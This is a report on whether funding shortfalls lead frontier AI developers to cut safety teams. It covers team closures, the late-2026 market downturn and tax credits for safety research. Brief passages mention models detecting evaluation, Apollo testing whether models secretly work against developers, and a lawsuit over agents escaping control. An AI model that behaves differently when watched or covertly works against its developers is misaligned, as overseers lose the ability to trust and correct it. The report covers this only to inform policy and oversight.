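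Evaluation time is hard to judge from what companies publish. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release was more than two weeks. A company could give the same answer after cutting every other evaluator's access to a few days. Developers may also change a model after testing it. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations and had not mentioned them in the model card summary.

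Longer tests may not be more informative either. Anthropic warned investors that models may detect when they are being evaluated, which limits what the tests can show.

A developer can publish a short system card without having cut its safety work. Google DeepMind said that it put more detail in its full safety report for Gemini 3.0 Pro because it regarded that model, not 3.1 Pro, as its last new flagship. A long card does not guarantee thorough or independent testing, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over which findings from outside evaluators appear in their cards. Similarly, the main body of Anthropic's draft prospectus had about 80 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, but did not give the cost of safety research.

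A cut can take time to show up in publications. The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, at a time when most of the sources say its access to chips was getting worse. The number of posts can also rise because a company has lowered its bar for publishing. OpenAI started an alignment blog in December 2025 to share safety research still in progress.

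Departures attract the most attention. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike's stated reason was directly related to resources, but many people leave without giving a reason. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company, and those who broke the terms or refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it.

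Researchers may also resign over the danger of the technology. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, when the company had plenty of cash, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary. In a downturn that hits the whole industry, departures could fall while safety budgets shrink, because unhappy researchers would have nowhere else to work.

Regular figures on computing would be more useful than any of these signs, and Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly. But safety's share of research computing can rise even when the amount falls. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing for research, including six for safety. If a downturn cuts research to 50 units and safety to four, safety's share rises from 6% to 8%, although safety researchers have lost a third of their computing.

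To spot this, outsiders also need the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much computing power each of the five largest developers uses for research and for running its models. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and computing resources were among the major gaps, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

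Anthropic could also change its percentage by reclassifying work that serves both safety and capability. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check how it classifies the work and whether safety researchers actually get the chips.

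## What have AI developers done to safety teams when money was short?

Technology companies that were cutting costs in 2022 and 2023 laid off safety staff. Since then, frontier developers have broken up safety teams mostly when investors were eager to fund the companies, and the staff usually moved to other jobs in the same company. AI shares began to fall in October 2026, but by early December no published report had linked a cut in safety work at a frontier developer to a shortage of cash.

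Developers keep their safety budgets private, so the cases below are the ones that reached the press.

| Case | Date | Finances at the time | Reason given | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation team | September 2022 | First fall in revenue, but still very profitable | Other teams would take over the work | Most were to move, without a guaranteed job |
| Twitter, company-wide layoffs | November 2022 | Losing over $4m a day, according to its new owner | The losses | Dismissed |
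| Meta, company-wide layoffs | November 2022 to spring 2023 | Profitable, with weak revenue | Low revenue, then efficiency | Dismissed |
| Microsoft, ethics and society team | October 2022 to March 2023 | Profit of over $16bn a quarter | Reorganisation, then company-wide job cuts | Most moved, the last seven or so dismissed |
| Meta, Responsible AI team | November 2023 | Revenue and profit growing fast | Reorganisation around generative AI | Moved |
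| Stability AI, company-wide layoffs | April 2024 | Costs many times its revenue | Restructuring | About 10% of all staff dismissed, safety share unknown |
| OpenAI, Superalignment team | May 2024 | Valued at over $80bn | Spreading the work across research | Leaders resigned, the rest moved |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Had just raised $6.6bn | Its leader was leaving | Moved |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | A month away from raising $122bn | Routine reorganisation | Moved |
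| xAI, company-wide restructuring | February 2026 | Had raised $20bn in January and merged with SpaceX | Speed of execution | Some dismissed, others left, safety share unknown |
| OpenAI, Preparedness team (disputed) | July 2026 | Raised $122bn in March, losing $10bn a quarter | Streamlining before a share sale | Moved |

### Companies that were cutting costs

Twitter is the clearest case of a company that cut safety staff to save money. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, leaving the company with about $13bn of new debt. A week later he dismissed around half of its 7,500 employees, and wrote that he had no choice because the company was losing money. The layoffs removed nearly all of a team that studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated people unfairly. But Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff and that front-line moderators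 were the least affected.

Australia's online safety regulator later used its legal powers to get exact numbers. By May 2023, Twitter had 30% fewer trust and safety workers, including contractors, and 80% fewer safety engineers. Musk told the BBC that spring that he had cut total staff by about 80%. Safety engineers were cut at about the same rate as staff overall, while most of the moderators stayed. Users and advertisers notice quickly when moderation stops, but they may take much longer to notice that nobody is improving the systems behind it.

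Twitter's figures are the closest thing in the table to a measurement of safety cuts at a company short of cash, and they are available only because a regulator could demand them. But Twitter was not a frontier AI developer, and Musk disagreed with its old moderation policies, so money was not his only motive.

Microsoft had plenty of money when it cut its ethics and society team. In January 2023 it announced 10,000 job cuts and, a few days later, a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, a reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere, and Microsoft dismissed the remaining seven or so in March 2023. Platformer also obtained a recording of a manager telling the team that senior leaders were pressing hard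 to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. That sounds more like the opportunity-cost effect than the cash effect, even though the final dismissals were part of a cost-cutting round. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules.

Meta has broken up safety teams both when its revenue was falling and when it was growing. It closed Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products, soon after reporting its first fall in revenue. It then cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, some of them in trust and safety. In November 2023, when revenue was again growing by more than 20% a year, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI.

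Of the companies in the table, Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to running out of money. Forbes reported that it was on course to spend about $99m on computing in 2023, against revenue of $11m. Its chief executive resigned in March 2024, and it laid off staff in April. The press did not report how many of them, if any, worked on safety, so the case shows little about how developers treat safety teams when money is short.

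### Closures while capital was plentiful

None of the explanations below for OpenAI's closure of Superalignment in May 2024, or for departures around that time, involves a lack of money. OpenAI said that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company, including two researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and gave up shares so that he could criticise it. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

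Two months later OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The company said he would still do core safety work. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, so the move put a senior safety researcher on one of its most commercially important projects. The move is consistent with the opportunity-cost effect, though a single reassignment can have many causes.

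The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work). Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to research and publish, and OpenAI spread his team across other departments. The Mission Alignment team explained and promoted OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company, which was arguably closer to communications than to safety research. It reportedly had six or seven members when OpenAI reassigned them in February 2026.

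xAI is harder to judge. It had lost half of its founders by February 2026, and Musk wrote that the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays a different account from former employees. One said that many people had grown disillusioned, partly because of weak safety standards, and another that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Both were anonymous, and neither said how many safety staff xAI had before the restructuring. If the second one was right, there was little left to cut.

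### What happened to the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had tested whether OpenAI's models could contribute to a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* linked the decision to the company's plans for an initial public offering and to Sam Altman's request that staff drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT.

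OpenAI denies the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe senior staff who each take responsibility for one kind of risk, and they disagree mainly about what to call this arrangement. The Financial Times placed the staff within existing teams and concluded that the Preparedness team no longer existed, while OpenAI counts them as the team. Engadget refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If that is correct, the change saved OpenAI little or no money.

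The reorganisation could still have weakened safety work. Constantin points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. The previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left in July. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. Someone with both jobs has to weigh safety tests against research deadlines, which a separate head of safety would not have to do.

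Preparing for a share sale might put pressure on a company even when it has enough cash, much like the profit targets associated with higher injury rates in other industries. But OpenAI was also adding costs that summer. In August, it said new safety monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). A month later, Altman ruled out a share sale that year.

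### Was money the cause?

What happened to the staff of a closed safety team is a rough guide to why the company closed it. A company that needs cash has to dismiss people, while one in a hurry to release products can give them other work. OpenAI kept the members of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment unless they chose to leave, so it saved almost nothing in salaries by closing the teams. Dismissals happened mainly at Twitter and Meta in 2022 and 2023, when both were trying to save money.

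The pattern has exceptions. Microsoft laid people off while making huge profits, and xAI did so just after a large funding round. Some closures may have had little to do with either effect. Superalignment closed after both its leaders resigned, six months after one of them voted to remove Altman, and AGI Readiness closed because its leader left.

The table over-represents closures, because a closure makes news and a team that quietly hires ten more researchers usually doesn't. Few people outside OpenAI noticed when it set up Mission Alignment four months after closing Superalignment. The table also omits companies that were short of money and left their safety teams alone. So although many teams closed in a boom, the table can't show that money hardly matters or that plentiful money makes things worse.

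Booms have also lasted longer than slumps. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the five frontier developers had 55 quarters between them (11 each), and capital was plentiful for most of that time. The table has five cases from that period, including the disputed one, or about one for every 11 quarters. Finding out whether a shortage of money raises that rate would require a similar number of quarters in which frontier developers were short of money. There were hardly any before October 2026, since Meta's 2022 slump affected its advertising business and Stability AI was never a leading developer.

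The cases show that a developer may break up a safety team even when it has plenty of money, though a shortage could still put safety work at greater risk.

### The market turns in October 2026

The first large test of that began after the Nasdaq Composite reached a record high on October 6. By October 30 the index was 7.8% lower, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts funding target by $10 billion, FT reports*. It fell another 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, which was its worst week since March 2020. The index had its worst November since the 2008 financial crisis, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*.

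NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* describes several causes. The US central bank had raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and promised tougher regulation of AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal, but the board reinstated him 11 days later. Investors also worried that AI companies were paying for one another's purchases.

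These causes would not all affect safety budgets in the same way. Higher interest rates make cash scarcer. Expected regulation also lowers share prices, but it gives developers a reason to do more safety work, because new laws may soon require it. A fall in share prices caused partly by expected regulation is therefore a poor test of what a shortage of money alone would do.

OpenAI raised $122bn in March at a valuation of $852bn, and in early autumn it sought another $30bn at $1.4tn. Rai (2026) reports in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* that some investors refused to pay that price and others were tired of putting large sums into AI companies. By October 23 OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25tn. A week later it also cut the amount to $20bn, and the Financial Times expected the first payments to total less than that because some investors had reduced their share.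 According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*, one backer said the fundraising had begun amid enthusiasm before the market reversed sharply.

The missing $10bn would have covered about 12 weeks of OpenAI's operating losses at the third-quarter rate. Investors had become more cautious about how much they put in, but even the lower valuation was nearly 50% above the one in March.

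Anthropic, by contrast, raised more than it had first planned. In early October, prospective buyers valued it at up to $2tn, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By early November, after the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% in one day, they were discussing $1.2tn to $1.3tn. Anthropic still increased the number of shares on sale and priced them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

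Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17. They fell below $83 on November 24 and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the slump mainly to investors' doubts about the returns on AI spending and to the trouble at Nvidia. It also reports that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280m of shares a day after the debut.

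If Anthropic had sold its 956 million new shares at $73.85 instead of $83, it would have received about $9bn less, only about 4% of the cash it had after the listing. By December 3 the shares had reached a record $122.18. The downturn in Anthropic's share price lasted less than two weeks and never left the company short of cash.

Mint's *OpenAI's $30 billion funding ambition shrinks to $20 billion* reports that the rating agency S&P turned negative on Meta's AA- credit rating on October 30 because of the company's AI spending and rising debt. An AA- rating is still very strong, so Meta could borrow, but it had less room to increase spending without paying more for loans.

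### Did OpenAI's run rate fall from $70bn to $50bn?

OpenAI almost certainly didn't lose over a quarter of its sales in two months, although two press reports give that impression when read alone. On September 29 Reuters reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70bn, and the Wall Street Journal put it at $50bn for the end of November. But Reuters had reported on October 8 that the September figure was almost $50bn.

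Both of the earlier figures were for September, and the higher one came mainly from the attempt, reported by Business Standard, to match Anthropic's way of counting. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors may have reached $70bn by taking their estimate of about $40bn for August and adding the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. But according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, the 70% was growth since the start of July, when revenue was lower than in August. If so, the investors counted part of the summer's growth twice.

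Accounts differ over who made the mistake. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated almost $70bn to investors, while Business Today says the investors calculated the figure. The confusion may also have come from a forecast. According to The Paypers, OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its run rate had reached $50bn and would rise to $70bn by the end of 2026.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue gives a way to check which figure is right. If the run rate grew steadily by 70% between the start of July and the end of September, each figure implies a different amount of revenue for the quarter:

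| Run rate at the end of September | Implied run rate at the start of July | Implied revenue for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | $29bn | $9.9bn |
| $70bn | $41bn | $13.9bn |

OpenAI's reported revenue for the quarter was $10bn, which fits an annual run rate of $50bn but not $70bn, at least by OpenAI's own way of counting. The previous quarter's revenue of $6.7bn, or about $27bn a year, also fits a run rate of $29bn at the start of July.

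OpenAI's growth did stall that autumn. Its revenue run rate rose by 70% in three months and then stayed flat for two. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, put the November run rate nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, so the outlook must have been about $62bn. Investors in OpenAI told the Journal that they had grown more concerned about the company's finances. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, fell by as much as 10% in Tokyo after the report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

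Missing a revenue target can strain budgets even if sales are not falling. If OpenAI hired people and rented chips expecting a run rate of $62bn, it now has to find up to $12bn a year from investors, reserves or cuts. OpenAI may have expected the gap during the autumn, but outsiders learned of it only in December.

### Changes to safety work since October

Two groups of safety staff lost their jobs in the days before the market peak, so the fall in AI shares can't have caused those job losses.

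*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 2 that Meta was letting go of the people it had hired in June from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including the three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Virtue AI had developed automated attacks that look for weaknesses in AI systems and safeguards that limit what the systems can do in use. A Meta spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said that the company's AI lab was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Nobody outside Meta can check that explanation, but there is no sign that the company was trying to save money. It had hired the team only four months earlier, and one small start-up's salaries would make no difference to a company of Meta's size.

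OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. OpenAI disputed this and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI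 risks*, and neither side has suggested that the company fired them to save money.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but it had not done so by mid-November. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin work inside the company. METR will carry out two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

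The programme expanded safety work at OpenAI, the developer whose funding had suffered most. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that the company was also responding to outside pressure. It had promised independent assessments in a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and California had just sued it over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" of its AI agents. With that much attention on OpenAI, a public retreat from safety testing would have harmed the company whatever the state of its finances. This suggests outside pressure can outweigh a tighter market for capital, at least for work that outsiders can see.

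Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, he had promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

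The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about Anthropic's training delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so the announcement after the listing was only partly new. The post nevertheless accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, which protected that quarter's sales.

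The delay probably cost Anthropic little cash. At the rate estimated for early 2026, leaving all its research computing idle for six weeks would have cost about $1.4bn, less than 1% of the cash it had after the listing. The real figure must be much lower, because other research continued and Anthropic had more customers than chips to serve them. The main harm to Anthropic is lost time against competitors, which Amodei described as rarely more than a few months behind.

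Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, so safety researchers should be able to use the newest model during that time without competing with capabilities researchers, though Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

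The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the shares were joining a major index, so the rise does not show how investors judged the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not.

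Press coverage up to early December reported no downturn-related changes in safety staffing, hiring or spending at Google or xAI. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, especially at xAI, which had previously disclosed little about its safety staff.

### How much can two months show?

Two months without a reported cash-driven safety cut is weak evidence that developers protect safety in a downturn. During the boom, each frontier developer had a safety reorganisation or a similar case about once every 11 quarters on average. At that rate, there is a 74% chance that none of the five would have one in a two-month period. If the downturn had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 55%.

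The two developers that had just raised money were not yet short of it either. OpenAI said it ended September with more than $130bn on its balance sheet. If all of that was cash, it would cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. The market had reduced what OpenAI could add to its reserves, but the company had spent little of them so far. Anthropic had even more money than OpenAI after its listing.

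Companies also take time to respond. Meta reported its first fall in revenue in July 2022 and began mass layoffs in November. Microsoft's ethics team lost most of its members five months before it closed. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, at least in 2023 and 2024, so a decision in December 2026 to give safety researchers fewer chips might not take effect until the new year. The first signs visible to outsiders could take months longer. Because regulators and courts are watching, a developer would also have good reason to shrink a team quietly rather than close it.

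Financial pressure may be greater in 2027. OpenAI hopes to go public that year and must first explain to investors why its growth stalled. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic's shares, as early investors and employees are gradually allowed to sell theirs.

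## Would tax relief keep safety work funded at a company that makes losses?

Most tax relief does little for a loss-making company, because it reduces a tax bill that the company doesn't have. A credit paid in cash would help. But the best-known proposal for an AI safety credit requires a developer to increase its safety spending every year, so a developer that had to cut that spending would lose the credit.

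### How tax relief works

- A deduction lowers the profit on which a company pays tax. The combined federal and state tax rate on US companies is about 25.6%, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Putting Innovation at the Center of Pro-Growth Tax Policy* (2026). At that rate, deducting $400m of safety spending saves a profitable company $103m.
- A credit lowers the tax itself. A 25% credit on the same $400m takes $100m off the bill.
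- A refundable credit pays out in cash whatever the company can't use. A company that owes no tax receives the whole $100m.
- A carryforward is a loss or an unused credit that the company keeps to reduce its tax in later years.

An ordinary tax deduction covers safety researchers' pay in the same way as advertising, so cutting a given amount from either saves a company the same after tax. To make safety cheaper relative to other spending, a government has to offer a credit or an extra deduction that applies only to safety.

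### Which rules can a frontier developer use?

US law offers companies both a deduction and a credit for research. A 2025 tax law let them once again deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it, instead of over several years. Under the previous rule, a company that earned $1bn and spent it all on research could deduct only part of the cost that year, so it owed tax despite making no profit. The change helps a developer that roughly breaks even. It covers only research done in the United States, so a US developer deducts the cost of a safety team in London more slowly than that of one in San Francisco.

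The US research credit rewards companies for research in general, whether the work makes a model safer or more capable. A company that owes no tax can usually only carry the credit forward to later years.

Since 2015, very small firms have also been able to use the credit against payroll taxes, which employers owe even when they make a loss. According to the think tank ITIF, only firms with gross receipts below $5m qualify. Anthropic would not, since it takes in that much about every 40 minutes at its third-quarter pace.

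The larger developers can't benefit from tax relief until they owe tax, and their past losses may postpone that. Anthropic had operating losses of $2.98bn in 2024 and $8.06bn in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Including the first nine months of 2026 brings the total to about $12.3bn. If its tax losses equalled that total and it repeated its second-quarter profit of $974m every quarter, Anthropic would use them up in just over three years. The far larger net loss it reported for the first half of 2026 came mostly from a non-cash charge, which probably brings no matching tax deduction.

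The true wait could be shorter because US law lets past losses cancel only part of a later year's profit. Some tax would therefore fall due earlier, and Anthropic could use saved credits against part of it. The wait could also be longer, because the 2025 law also lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. A developer that keeps buying chips and hiring researchers can go for years without a taxable profit, even as its sales grow.

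OpenAI is further from paying tax. It had a reported operating loss of $20.9bn in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Google and Meta can use their deductions and credits immediately because they make large profits elsewhere. xAI's position depends on whether its parent, SpaceX, has taxable profits. If it does, a joint tax return would let SpaceX use xAI's deductions against them.

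So the current US tax rules help most at companies that can already pay for safety work out of other profits, and least at companies like OpenAI that depend on investors.

The UK and Canada pay research tax credits in cash to some companies that make losses. Their most generous terms are for smaller firms, though, and each country supports only research done within its borders. A British credit could help pay for an American developer's London safety team, but not for its much larger teams in California.

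### What waiting costs

Suppose two developers each spend $400m on safety and earn a 25% credit. The first owes enough tax to use the $100m now. The second makes losses and expects to use its credit in five years. If it discounts future money at 15% a year, the credit is worth about half as much to it:

$100m ÷ 1.15⁵ = $49.7m

At a discount rate of 18%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in November 2026, the credit is worth less than $44m. If the second developer also has a 30% chance of failing before it can use the credit, the value drops to about $31m. A refundable credit would give it the same $100m as the first developer.

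Making the company wait is also a poor use of public money. If a government can borrow at 4%, promising $100m in five years' time costs it $82m in today's money, but the promise is worth only $50m to the company. Delayed relief does avoid paying companies that fail in the meantime, which a refundable credit would not.

The $100m would not rescue a developer in serious trouble, since the hypothetical developer that burns $30bn a year would spend it in just over a day. The credit can protect safety work only by making it cheaper than the company's other spending options.

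In the earlier formula, the last dollar of safety spending must save 1 + *c* + *p* dollars, where *c* is the extra value of a dollar when cash is scarce and *p* is the profit forgone on other work. A 25% refundable credit returns 25 cents of that dollar, and each returned cent also carries the extra value *c*, so the required saving falls by 0.25 × (1 + *c*). A credit that the company can use only after five years lowers it by about 0.12.

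The table uses the earlier example, in which a downturn raised *c* from zero to 0.40 and lowered *p* from 0.50 to 0.20. Each figure in the table is the amount that the last dollar of safety spending must save.

| Tax treatment | Boom | Downturn |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | $1.50 | $1.60 |
| 25% credit, usable after five years | $1.38 | $1.48 |
| 25% refundable credit | $1.25 | $1.25 |

Both credits support more safety work than no credit. With the delayed credit, the hurdle still rises by 10 cents in the downturn, as it does with no credit, so the company still cuts safety work. With the refundable credit, the hurdle does not rise. It is exactly the same in the boom and the downturn only because of the numbers used here, but a refundable credit always weakens the cash effect, because it pays out when cash is most valuable.

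This assumes that the refund arrives quickly. Governments normally pay refunds after a company has filed its tax return, which could be a year after it paid the researchers. In a downturn, a developer could struggle to borrow against the refund. Quarterly advance payments would solve this, although the government would have to recover the money from any company that turned out not to qualify.

### Credits designed for AI safety

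Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published the most detailed proposal. Its memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, calls for a 25% credit on research into AI security and responsible development, to expire after ten years unless Congress renews it. To qualify, a developer would have to:

- spend more on this research than it did the year before
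- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them
- maintain a public policy that explains how it assesses and handles the risks of its models.

The first condition is a strict version of a maintenance-of-effort rule, which normally requires a company only to keep up its earlier spending. The research could fall into any of eight areas, which include alignment and protection against attacks but also data privacy, bias and how people and AI systems work together.

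The group wanted Congress to include the credit in the tax package that became the 2025 law. Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation at the time, and Axios judged that they would probably find a financial incentive easier to accept. The law passed without the credit.

The group's example, in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, leaves some doubt about how much the credit would be worth. The example is a developer with $1bn of pre-tax income and $40m of qualifying research. Haykel takes 25% of the $40m and describes the resulting $10m as income exempt from tax. Exempting $10m of income saves at most about $2.6m at the combined US rate, or 6.4% of the research spending. An ordinary 25% credit would save the full $10m. A law would have to specify whether it grants an exemption or a credit, because the credit is worth almost four times as much.

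Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for loss-making developers. If it were transferable, a developer with no tax to pay could sell its credit to a profitable company. A buyer might pay $90m for a $100m credit, so the developer would get most of the money at once and the government would not have to give cash to a company that pays no tax. But in a recession fewer companies owe enough tax to want to buy credits, so the price would probably fall when developers most needed to sell.

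*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an extra deduction instead. A developer would deduct its safety costs as usual and then deduct half of them again. A profitable company that spent $400m on safety would deduct another $200m and save about $51m in tax. A loss-making company would save nothing at first, but it would have a larger loss to carry forward. The author concludes that the idea has more problems than likely benefits.

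In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products, tax penalties that increase for developers that don't comply, and public safety research funded by the penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's later article, *Racing to Safety* (2026), describes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

The credit for customers could help a developer that owes no tax because of its losses, by raising its sales or letting it charge more. But the benefit would depend on sales, so it would shrink in a slump. The credit would also require someone to certify which products are safe.

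Taking back tax benefits would hardly deter a struggling developer that had never been able to use any. A cash penalty would be a stronger deterrent, but it could leave even less money for safety work. A regulator could avoid that by letting the developer spend the penalty on fixing the problem it was penalized for.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 implies a smaller gap, with other research using about 16 times as much computing as safety research. Even at that ratio, a 25% discount on safety would be small compared with the rewards for a more capable model.

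### OpenAI asked for a different credit

In autumn 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to extend a 35% tax credit for the chip industry to AI data centres, makers of AI servers and parts for the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

A 35% credit on a $10bn data centre would be worth $3.5bn, 35 times as much as the $100m safety credit in the example. Companies can already take the chip credit in cash, so a wider version on the same terms would help even a loss-making developer.

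Cheaper computing power would lower the price of every test safety researchers run, but it would help the rest of the company much more. If a developer divided new research capacity as Anthropic divided its own that July, safety would get 6% of it. A chip credit could also encourage a developer to spend on hardware instead of researchers, since only hardware would get the discount.

A wider chip tax credit would do little to help a developer already struggling with its bills. The money would go to whoever built the data centre, often a supplier, and the developer would still owe its agreed rent. The credit would mainly support new construction. If the government wanted the credit to support safety too, it could require developers that benefited to reserve some of the new computing capacity for safety research.

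### What happens when safety spending falls?

If the following year is bad and the loss-making developer cuts its safety budget from $400m to $350m, its credit falls from $100m to zero, because the rule requires spending to exceed the previous year's.

The rule still has some use in a downturn. In Haykel's example the credit applies to all qualifying spending, so growth appears to be a condition for getting any credit at all. If the credit is refundable, a developer that spends $401m gets $100m back and pays about $301m overall. If it cuts spending to $350m, it gets nothing back, so the smaller budget costs it more. A developer that can cover the spending until the refund arrives therefore has good reason not to make the cut.

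That incentive almost disappears if the developer has to wait five years for the credit. Spending $401m would then cost about $351m after the credit, about the same as spending $350m with no credit. The developer also needs an extra $51m in cash now, when it can least afford it.

The rule is an even weaker deterrent if the developer needs to make a deep cut. Halving the budget to $200m saves money whether or not the credit is refundable. The following year, the developer would need to spend only slightly more than $200m to qualify again, and would receive about $50m for a programme half its former size.

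A one-year comparison also puts steady spenders at a disadvantage. A developer that spends $400m every year never qualifies, because its spending never grows. One that alternates between $200m and $400m receives $100m every second year, although it spends less on average and repeatedly disrupts its own research.

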